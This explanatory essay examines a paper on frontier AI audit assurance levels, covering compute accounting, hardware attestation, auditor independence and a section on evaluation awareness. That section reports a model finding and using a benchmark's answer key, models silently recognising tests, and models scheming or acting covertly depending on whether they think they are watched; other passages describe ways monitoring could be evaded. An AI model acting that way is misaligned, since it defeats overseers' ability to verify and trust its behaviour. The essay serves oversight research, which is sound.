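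One of her main tasks is to reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations. Suppose the company reports that its model solved 14 of 100 hacking tasks, below its own limit of 20. The auditor picks 30 of the tasks at random and reruns them under the conditions the company described. About four successes would fit the reported score. Twelve would suggest that the company gave the model fewer attempts than it claimed, or ran the test several times and reported the lowest score.

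Reproducing a test does not correct flaws in its design. If the company gave the model too little time for each task, the auditor would get the same reassuring score by rerunning the test. She therefore also does extensive red-teaming of her own and uses her access to the model's internals to look for sandbagging.

She also has to establish that customers are using the model she tested. Statistical model signatures can help, because a model's choice of words follows patterns that depend on its weights. For example, the auditor might ask both the test model and the public product to finish the same sentence 1,000 times. If one chose "blue" 620 times and the other 410 times, chance could not explain the difference. The company might have swapped the model, or only changed its settings or instructions, and she would have to find out which. According to the paper, researchers have hardly studied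 whether such methods can detect changes to a system's instructions or classifiers, so matching signatures would be better evidence that the model is the same than that the whole system is.

On the organisational side, the auditor interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams, and compares their accounts with release checklists, records of decisions and logs of escalated concerns. At the invented company, she would read the committee's minutes for the release and ask an engineer about the days before it. If the minutes recorded approval on Tuesday but the engineer remembered customers using the model on Monday, she would have found a discrepancy that an AAL-1 interview about reporting lines would not reveal.

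The example conclusion combines both kinds of work. In it, the auditors state that they independently reproduced the company's evaluations of the model's abilities and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure for this deployment. Unlike the AAL-1 example, this is a positive statement, so it is false if the company skipped a step.

AAL-2 calls for accredited organisations, with a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit. People who leave an AI company must wait before auditing it, and auditors must disclose the terms of the engagement and avoid depending on one client for their income. This last rule will be difficult to apply, because benchmarks in other fields set the threshold for concern at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for five frontier AI companies, charging each the same, would get 20 per cent of its fees from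 each. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could take on other kinds of client.

### AAL-3: years of access to the whole company

An AAL-3 engagement lasts several years, and everything the company does is in scope unless someone gives a reason to exclude it. The auditors have white-box access to all models and can examine any system, process or decision. They can interview anyone relevant and continuously read internal messages about safety and security. At the invented company, they would review the committee's decision while its members were making it, whereas an AAL-2 auditor would probably reconstruct it from minutes months later.

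At this level, the auditors have to consider models that nobody has shown them. Compute accounting limits how large such a model could be. It means systematically tracking a company's use of computing power to check that it matches the company's description.

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. It logs 4 million for known training runs, 2.2 million for serving customers, and 0.8 million for experiments, maintenance and idle time, leaving 0.2 million unexplained. If the auditors and the company have agreed that a major training run uses at least 1 million chip-hours, the company can't have hidden an entire major run on these chips that month.

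The auditors would still have to investigate the gap, because 0.2 million unexplained chip-hours a month would be enough for a major run after five months. They would also need a complete list of chips. If the company secretly rented another 2,000, it would gain 1.44 million chip-hours a month, and the accounts for the first 10,000 could still balance.

Compute accounting shows how much computing power went into a job, but a log entry reading "training run 12" may be false. Proof of training is meant to provide evidence of what the company did. In one approach, the company saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and records a digital fingerprint of each snapshot and of the data for the next interval. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor later picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks whether the result matches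 the next snapshot. If the company had faked 100 of 1,000 intervals, 30 random checks would miss all the fakes only about 4 per cent of the time. This method needs a reliable way to repeat training on the same data, and the paper lists it among the subjects that still need research.

The auditors also use automated monitoring to detect when a model's behaviour drifts or the company changes a deployment. The paper's example conclusion at this level is that the auditors can continuously see all major training runs and deployments, and that compute accounting confirms there are no undisclosed runs above the agreed threshold. The conclusion includes the threshold because compute accounting doesn't rule out smaller runs.

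Several accredited auditors work under a lead auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. This is much stricter than requiring the fee to be disclosed, because a company that can't choose whether to pay has less influence over what its auditor finds.

The descriptions do not specify how to grade an audit that meets some requirements of one level and some of another. If a company paid its auditor directly but gave it white-box access for three years, the access would fit AAL-3 but the auditor's independence would not. The sensible rule would be to report the highest level that the audit fully meets, then list what went beyond it. Otherwise, a company could get a higher level by giving a friendly auditor more access.

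### AAL-4: methods from arms control

AAL-4 is meant to support a conclusion even if a well-resourced company, or a government behind it, takes every opportunity to cheat. The auditing literature has no agreed definition of "very high assurance", so the authors borrowed from the verification of arms control treaties. They suggest this level may eventually be necessary if the United States and China agree on basic AI safety standards and neither trusts the other to comply.

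At this level, much of the evidence comes from hardware. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of its identity, settings and operating state. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so an auditor can detect whether someone has changed the statement afterwards. A company could also tamper with the chip itself, so the auditors take some chips apart to look for alterations, which destroys the chips.

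The company's logs must also be tamper-evident. For example, each entry can contain a fingerprint of the previous one, so that if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The software that produces these records should be open source and formally verified, which means it has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Another team attacks the verification system to find out whether someone could cheat undetected.

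Other methods are much simpler. Auditors make unannounced visits to data centres, interview staff at short notice, and offer rewards to employees who report theft or unaccounted-for computing power. An engineer who knows about a secret data centre could report it even if compute accounting had missed it for years.

Nuclear weapons inspectors have long had the problem that an inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal the other's secrets. An AI company has the same problem with its model weights. It could vet the auditors thoroughly and divide the sensitive material among them so that nobody sees all of it. A more technical answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else. Another proposal is to use data diodes, connections that carry information in only one direction. A data centre could use one to report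 that it is still running an audited model, and nobody could send commands in through it.

The example conclusion for AAL-4 is that hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm that the company has obeyed agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Governments would probably have to take part, since the work may require security clearances and access to national security information. It is unclear how many audit teams AAL-4 needs, because the summary of the levels requires several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, while the longer description allows "one or more" lead auditors with subcontractors. Requiring several teams is safer, because a company that deceived or bribed one team would still have to deceive or bribe the others.

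### Older terms and rival scales

The names of the levels only partly match the terms accountants use. AAL-1 shares the name "limited assurance", but the glossary matches reasonable assurance to AAL-2, which is labelled "moderate". AAL-3 and AAL-4 are presented as going beyond reasonable assurance. An accountant who saw "moderate assurance" on a report might well assume it meant something weaker than an ordinary financial audit.

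AAL-2 also matches reasonable assurance only loosely in substance. Reasonable assurance covers fraud as well as error, but an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. On this point, the aims of reasonable assurance are therefore closer to those of AAL-3. Financial auditors have a poor record of finding deliberate fraud, so the difference between reasonable assurance and AAL-2 may be smaller in practice.

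Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* uses the same labels for a different scale, in a scheme for proving that an AI system's controls work. At its AAL-1, a company declares its controls. At AAL-2, it can show that the controls run on live requests, for example by blocking tools that nobody has allowed. At AAL-3, the system issues a digitally signed receipt for every decision the controls govern.

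These steps grade the evidence that a company's own system produces, regardless of how much of the model an outsider can examine. A company could reach AAL-2 on this scale by showing that its filters run, without anyone repeating its safety tests or interviewing its engineers. A buyer who sees only "AAL-2" in a sales brochure should ask which scale it refers to.

AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations rather than levels. These include disclosing who the evaluators are, what they examined, what limits they had on access and publication, and whether they depend financially on the company. AVERI staff helped to write it, and Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed "gold standard" to follow. It could work well alongside the AALs, because its disclosures would show readers whether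 the auditor had the access that the stated level requires.

According to Fortune, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. An evaluator could use that access for a week of simple questions or for a much deeper examination, so a company's compliance would not show which AAL the evaluator's work had reached.

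### When a higher level is worth its cost

The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For illustration, they suggest that the most advanced companies could be defined as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available at the time. They leave later choices open because those will depend on how the technology and its risks develop.

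They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Automation may make audits cheaper, but greater risks may justify more testing, which would use up the savings. A company that updates its products often could also underestimate its costs if it relies on the AAL-1 figure. If it released four models in a year and needed a new AAL-1 audit for each, it would pay between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, at least as much as the starting price of an AAL-2 audit.

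Suppose 40 banks use an AI agent to make payments, and an auditor has to decide whether outsiders can hijack it. If she wrongly concluded that they can't, the banks would lose a total of $60 million. The costs below are chosen to fit the paper's estimates, and the chances of a wrong favourable conclusion are invented.

| Level | Cost of the audit | Chance of a wrong conclusion | Expected loss | Total |
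|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $0.45 million | 10% | $6.0 million | $6.45 million |
| AAL-2 | $1.5 million | 5% | $3.0 million | $4.5 million |
| AAL-3, for one year | $4.0 million | 3% | $1.8 million | $5.8 million |

AAL-2 has the lowest total. Moving up from AAL-1 costs another $1.05 million and reduces the expected loss by $3 million. Moving from AAL-2 to AAL-3 costs another $2.5 million but reduces the expected loss by only $1.2 million. That move would be worthwhile only if a wrong conclusion cost the banks more than $125 million.

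The result is sensitive to figures that nobody has. If AAL-3 reduced the chance of a wrong conclusion to 1 per cent instead of 3, its total would be $4.6 million, almost the same as for AAL-2. The chances would also change if the company had a strong reason to deceive its auditor. Conclusions at the lower levels would lose reliability faster, because auditors there take more of what the company tells them on trust. The paper therefore suggests higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

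The example also shows why the market may choose too low a level. Each bank stands to lose $1.5 million, so moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 saves it $75,000 on average, and no single bank would pay $1.05 million for that. If all 40 shared the cost, each would pay about $26,000. The company selling the agent could include the audit's cost in its price, or an insurer covering many of the banks could demand the better audit. Brundage expects pressure from insurers, large customers and investors.

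Even the shared calculation leaves out people who never agreed to rely on the agent, such as employees who don't get their wages because someone hijacked the payment system. Neither the banks nor the seller would have to count all of those losses. This is a good argument for a government to set a minimum level, at least for systems that could do serious harm to outsiders.

### Readiness dates and progress so far

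In January 2026, the authors thought auditors could already carry out AAL-1 and had done so in early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready in early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If significant investment started soon, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, though both dates were uncertain.

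The date for AAL-2 has passed, and some of what it needs still seems to be missing. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) still argued for a new body to provide accreditation, funding and independence. AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, so the lack of an established accreditation system is a serious obstacle. In much of the market, safety claims about AI rely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies choose. The Federation overstates this when it says they rely "entirely" on these sources, because British and American government institutes have also tested models before release.

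A company could still give an auditor the access and time that AAL-2 requires without waiting for an accreditation system. But the methods would be less standardised than intended, and another auditor might do quite different work under the same label. In late September 2026, NPR found that outside evaluators were working without uniform rules and had much less power than the companies they assessed.

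That month, executives of six large technology companies signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could keep this promise by hiring an evaluator for three weeks of API testing. The promise may bring more outsiders into the companies, but it doesn't require the months of direct checking that distinguish AAL-2 from AAL-1.

Governments may move faster than the companies. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers US state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In November, Shanklin reported in *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) that a state research centre would check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it. Checking evidence directly is also the central idea of AAL-2, but to reach that level the centre would need access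 to logs, staff and decision records as well as models.

AAL-3 looks unlikely to be achieved by early 2027. It requires an oversight body, a way of paying auditors that bypasses the companies, and compute accounting across whole data centres. Even if all of these existed in January 2027, an audit started then would take years to produce the long monitoring record that AAL-3 describes.

Better evaluation methods may take longer to develop than better contracts. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Higher AALs require this wider scope. An AAL-3 auditor may therefore understand the company much better than an AAL-1 auditor, but find it harder to explain why a particular test score changed.

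In April 2026, AIGI, an AI governance group at Oxford, published two papers relevant to AAL-4. One is about fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, without relying on processors that both sides trust. The other is about verifiable chip manufacturing. Engineers have also tested confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves (sealed parts of a processor that keep their contents private). As of January, those trials had covered only small systems that no customer was using. To meet the late-2027 date, auditors would need methods that work on the largest models and across entire data centres, even if the company being audited tries to defeat them.

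## What each AI Assurance Level still takes on trust

At each AI Assurance Level (AAL), auditors check some things and assume others. A reader who doubts an assumption should also doubt any conclusion that depends on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes what auditors cannot detect at each level and most of what they assume. These descriptions are more useful than a label like "moderate assurance" because a reader can compare them with what she already believes about a company. But they barely cover what may be the weakest assumption, that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

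### One hidden system at four levels

Suppose the invented company whose safety committee must approve every release also runs a coding agent the committee never saw. The agent is used only inside the company, has no safety filters and can change files across the network. The head of safety left it off the list of systems he gave the auditor.

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. She tests the listed chatbot but never learns about the agent, whether the head of safety forgot it or hid it. She would also miss dangerous abilities that take skill to draw out, and cases where staff ignore the company's written procedures. She can still find abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation.

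At AAL-2, the auditor compares the documents with logs, decision records and interviews, and might notice computing time that no listed system explains. But she assumes that her samples are representative. If the company has 40 internal systems and she examines eight at random, she has an 80 per cent chance of missing the agent, and she is certain to miss it if she draws the eight from the head of safety's list. She also assumes that nobody is actively deceiving her, so she should catch carelessness and selective reporting of test results, but not a long-running effort to hide something.

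At AAL-3, every system is in scope and the auditors account for the company's computing power, so an agent that runs all day should leave a trace. But the auditors assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. If the company's engineers had altered the software that counts chip-hours, the accounts could balance while the agent was still running. The auditors would also miss chips tampered with before delivery, or collusion among several parties.

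The paper mentions the auditors' honesty and competence only at AAL-3, but readers rely on them at every level. An AAL-1 report may come from one small team, so the reader has to trust that team. It is easier to trust that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If three auditors each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being dishonest or incompetent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1 per cent. But if they all used the same monitoring software, and it had a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, the chance of a joint failure would rise to about 5 per cent.

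An honest auditor also has to see the relevant evidence. If the auditors divide sensitive material among themselves to protect trade secrets, a company that has bribed one of them could try to have the agent's records assigned to that auditor.

AAL-4 auditors attack their own monitoring system and take chips apart to look for tampering. They still have to trust that the company doesn't have a completely new way to evade them, and that nobody has secretly found a flaw in a well-studied cryptographic algorithm. The company might use such a flaw to forge the signatures on its chips' records and pass off the agent's work as that of an approved model.

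The paper's executive summary goes further and claims that AAL-4 auditors can "rule out the possibility of materially significant deception by the auditee". But the paper's detailed description says "No verification regime provides absolute guarantees". The two are compatible if "rule out" means "make very unlikely", but the difference would matter to a government relying on AAL-4 to verify a treaty with a rival. The detailed description is more accurate, because a team that fails to break the monitoring has shown only that the monitoring withstands the attacks they tried.

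| Level | What readers must accept | What auditors can therefore miss | How the next level tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's statements are true | Undisclosed systems, concealment, staff who ignore written policy | Auditors check statements against logs, records and interviews |
| AAL-2 | Samples are representative, and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Everything is in scope, and auditors track computing power |
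| AAL-3 | Monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, wide collusion, compromised chips | Separate teams attack the monitoring and inspect the chips |
| AAL-4 | Nobody has a wholly new evasion technique or can break well-studied cryptography | Deception that uses either | There is no higher level |

At higher levels, readers rely less on the company's word and more on equipment and software, so the number of assumptions doesn't simply fall. For example, an AAL-3 audit assumes that no one has tampered with its continuous monitoring, which an AAL-1 audit doesn't use. The change is usually an improvement because an auditor can test a chip more thoroughly than she can test whether a manager is sincere.

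### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole reached by treating one part as if it were enough, and describes four kinds.

**Portfolio blindness** comes from examining only a company's most visible or best-behaved system. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot refuses every request for help with dangerous chemistry. But if the company has also supplied a chemicals manufacturer with a version that has its chemistry filter switched off, an insurer would be wrong to apply that finding to all the company's products.

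**Configuration drift** happens when someone changes the system around the model. Suppose a filter scores each request for danger from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 50. Customers complain about unnecessary refusals, so an engineer raises the limit to 80. The model's weights haven't changed, but requests that score 60 now reach it. The auditor tested a configuration that customers no longer use.

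Safe parts can also **combine unsafely**. A criminal might divide a cyberattack into several tasks that look harmless and give each one to the chatbot from a different account. Each answer could pass a safety test, even though together they complete the attack. Researchers have demonstrated this tactic, and it has since turned up in real use. Assessing parts separately can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe.

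In a **boundary mismatch**, a company protects its public product well and its internal assets badly. For example, it might require customers to log in, limit their requests and watch for abuse, but store the model's weights on a research server where dozens of employees could copy them. A thief who took the weights could run the model without the public product's safeguards. According to the paper, at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

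An AAL-1 auditor can rule out only a few of these errors, such as mistaking tests of a bare model for tests of the system built around it. An AAL-2 auditor also confirms that the systems she tested are the ones in use, which rules out some configuration drift. At AAL-3, the remaining errors should be few and well defined, and at AAL-4, hardly any should be likely enough to matter.

The paper concludes that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis. The four cases support this, but even auditors who can see every part of a company have no standard method for combining evidence about models, computing hardware and management into one judgment. The paper calls for research on such a method. Until one exists, two AAL-3 auditors could have the same complete evidence and still disagree about how risky the company is.

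### Showing that nothing is missing

An auditor can check a list of 12 systems by examining each one, but showing that no system was left off the list is much harder, because examining the listed systems won't reveal a missing one. This completeness problem also applies to incidents, training runs and internal test results.

The most difficult omissions are small actions with large consequences. An engineer can disable a safety feature by changing one setting, and someone can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Either could be a mistake or part of a deception.

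The paper's main low-tech proposal is to pay employees who report what the company has hidden, and to protect them from retaliation. Auditors can also compare private documents with public statements. They can work inside the company with the access of an ordinary employee, as American regulators do at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. The high-tech proposals include the compute accounting and proof of training that auditors use at AAL-3.

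Rewards work best for secrets that many people share. If 20 employees knew about a hidden training run, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be about 12 per cent. If only three knew, it would be about 73 per cent. The reward also has to outweigh any loss employees might expect on their shares in the company if the secret came out.

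Compute accounting has a similar limit because changing a setting uses almost no computing power, while a large training run uses a lot. Both methods are therefore good at exposing big secrets but often miss the small changes that make completeness so difficult. To catch those changes, auditors need to continuously monitor the settings and every route by which someone could copy the weights.

The paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and it cites the international standard on modified opinions as a precedent. That standard is more cautious, because a financial auditor who can't get records does not conclude that they must be bad. The cautious rule seems better for AI audits too, since a company may have legitimate secrets, but the auditor should always report the refusal.

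### Models that recognise a test

Even an auditor with complete records has to assume that a model behaves in tests much as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, makes this assumption doubtful. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions were unusually specific. It guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

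A model's output doesn't always show that it has recognised a possible test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal representations. The researchers found them in about 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test and 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. In a separate alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts. These rates come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

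The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's account of its tests of Opus 4.6. The model was less likely than its predecessor to voice suspicion that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. An auditor who counted only the voiced suspicions might have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Anthropic again reported "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" for a later model, Opus 4.8.

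Models from more than one company have this ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal states of each of six models. Its accuracy score was above 0.7 for every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 open models from seven families and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

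A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's behaviour. The best evidence that it does comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, because they altered this recognition directly. A model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming had also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement from that training may have come from models recognising the tests.

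Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential (ED) as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use:

ED = rate in tests − rate in use

In one example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the company claims that the rate in use is no more than 10 per cent. If other evidence suggests an ED (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) of −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5 − (−20), or 25 per cent, which exceeds the claimed limit even though the model passed the test.

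Running more tests and averaging the results does not reveal this gap. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like settings and never in realistic ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. If half the trials are test-like and half are realistic, each model scores 50 per cent overall. To tell the models apart, an auditor has to report the results for each setting separately.

How much evaluation awareness weakens an audit's conclusion depends on the claim. If a model writes working attack code in a test, it can write attack code, whether or not it suspected it was being tested. A claim about how often it does something is weaker, because the rate may differ in real use. Claims that a model rarely deceives people or hides its abilities are the weakest, since the model could be behaving well only when it recognises a test. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens evidence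 of safety more than evidence of danger, which is a problem because companies mostly want auditors to confirm safety.

An auditor could try to measure how well a model recognises her tests, but the result depends on how she sets up the measurement. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) shows models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. It found that the choice of model used to generate the ordinary transcripts accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in results and could change which models ranked as most aware. A prompt that drew out one model's awareness well could do little better than chance on another.

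The AALs only partly address this problem. An AAL-1 auditor can read a model's reasoning, so she may notice suspicions that are explicit there. At AAL-2, she also searches the model's internals for signs of sandbagging. AAL-3 adds extensive study of those internals and continuous monitoring of behaviour in deployment. The monitoring is probably the most useful addition because it gives evidence about actual use, but it would reveal little about behaviour that requires a rare opportunity, such as a chance to copy the model's own weights.

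AAL-4 adds less than its name suggests, because most of its extra methods are aimed at deception by the company rather than by its AI. Hardware attestation can show which model ran on which chip, but not how that model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. The paper says auditors will eventually need to rule out sophisticated deception "by human or machine". In January 2026, it predicted that AI systems would not be able to scheme to undermine an audit in very sophisticated ways for at least a few months. Those months have passed, but that doesn't prove any system can now do so.

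Evaluators disagree about how serious the problem already is. According to NPR, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Both could be right, because the BrowseComp model didn't need a long-term goal to spoil the test. Trying to find the correct answer was enough.

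*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often said it was aware of being tested. Declining was right if the tests could no longer support a conclusion. Auditors who do reach a conclusion should state separately what they assume about the model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 similarly treats the model's inability to undermine its own alignment assessment as a distinct claim, so a reader can challenge it without rejecting the rest of the argument.

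### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor can have good evidence and still report something false because the auditee chooses and pays her. In the best experiment on this, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat were chosen and paid, then checked their readings against independent ones (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

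Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had hired private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and be recertified every two years, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm could also lose its certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

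The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
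- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also arranged repeat readings at plants under the old system, to compare false reporting in the two groups. Auditors under the old system reported only 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. In the repeat readings, 59 per cent were above it. The auditors had reported most plants as just under the limit, where a report would attract little attention.

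| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Particulate readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have, so some false reporting remained. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so the use of better auditors does not fully explain the improvement.

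About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Part of the 0.21 difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting the weight of their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

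Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. The changes also depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the readings, and a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the work.

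Frontier AI audits differ from pollution audits in ways that limit the comparison. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, but two experts may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Assigning auditors at random would achieve much less when few firms are qualified to audit an AI company.

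The Gujarat experiment still points to a problem with the AAL scale. Accreditation, the main requirement for auditors at AAL-2, was in place there and did not stop auditors from misreporting. AAL-2 adds disclosed terms and limits on dependence on one client, which may help, but the audited company can still pay the auditor. AAL-3 is the first level to include payment from another source and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. Neither requires new technology, so there is a good case for including both at AAL-2.

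### Credit ratings and paid AI auditors

Critics of paid AI auditors often compare them with the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl applies the comparison to a proposal from the non-profit Fathom. Governments would set safety standards and license private organisations to verify that AI developers meet them, and participating developers would gain some protection from lawsuits.

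Banks bundled loans and paid credit rating agencies to rate the bundles. If one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more willing competitor. A strict agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies' survival. Scholl expects licensed AI verifiers to behave the same way, doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and price.

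A verifier might be more careful because it has a reputation to protect. Scholl grants that customers abandoned the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after Enron collapsed, but notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. He also doubts that buyers will demand strict verifiers. Someone buying a building wants it not to burn down, but someone buying an AI product may not bear the harm it does to others, and might even prefer a developer with a lenient verifier.

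His criticism applies best to a market where companies choose their verifiers and gain legal protection from the result. AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits need not bring such protection, but companies may still choose and pay their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "rubber stamping" under these conditions. It suggests that insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommends no particular model because there is little evidence about which would work. An insurer has a direct interest in accurate results, at least for the harms it covers.

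*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes a more specific proposal. Each leading AI company would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10–50 million at the spending levels the paper used. An independent non-profit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover an AAL-3 audit, which the AAL paper estimates would cost several million dollars a year. Assessors would also rotate between companies, though Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation alone does little.

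Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial reply, because in its second year auditors could still earn more by being accurate, rather than by pleasing the plant. To reward accuracy in this way, an AI oversight body would need a result to compare with the auditor's. It could sometimes pay a second team to repeat an audit with the same access, a form of inspection that the AAL paper recommends considering.

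Changing who pays auditors would not make them fully independent, because AI companies also control access to their models and might deny it to an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. NPR reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, does not take payment from AI companies in the usual way. But METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

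The same imbalance affects how much work evaluators can do. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its work and received four days, although evaluators often need at least 20, according to the industry's AEF-1 standard. Payment from a central fund would not by itself have given SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

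Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture will give Accenture's evaluators access like that of Anthropic's employees, which could help them find omissions. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. A harsh evaluation could therefore hurt Accenture's other business, even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

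### White-box access for three weeks

Suppose an auditor has full white-box access to a model, including its weights, but only three weeks. The access fits AAL-3, but the time fits only AAL-1. The scale also combines breadth, independence and the kind of deception the audit can withstand, and an audit can fall at a different level on each.

Bundling makes practical sense because a company that improves one element will often need to improve the rest. Deep access is of little use without time to exploit it, and independent auditors can't find much if the company shows them only one system. But some audits will be stronger on some elements than on others, so auditors need a rule for those cases.

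If an audit is reported at the highest level it fully meets, its weakest element determines the level, and the three-week audit is AAL-1. The drawback is that very different audits receive the same label. The scores below are invented and show which AAL, from 1 to 4, each element fits.

| Audit | Access | Time | Breadth | Independence | Average | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one model's weights for three weeks, paid for by an insurer | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
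| B: every system's public interface for three years, paid for by the company | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
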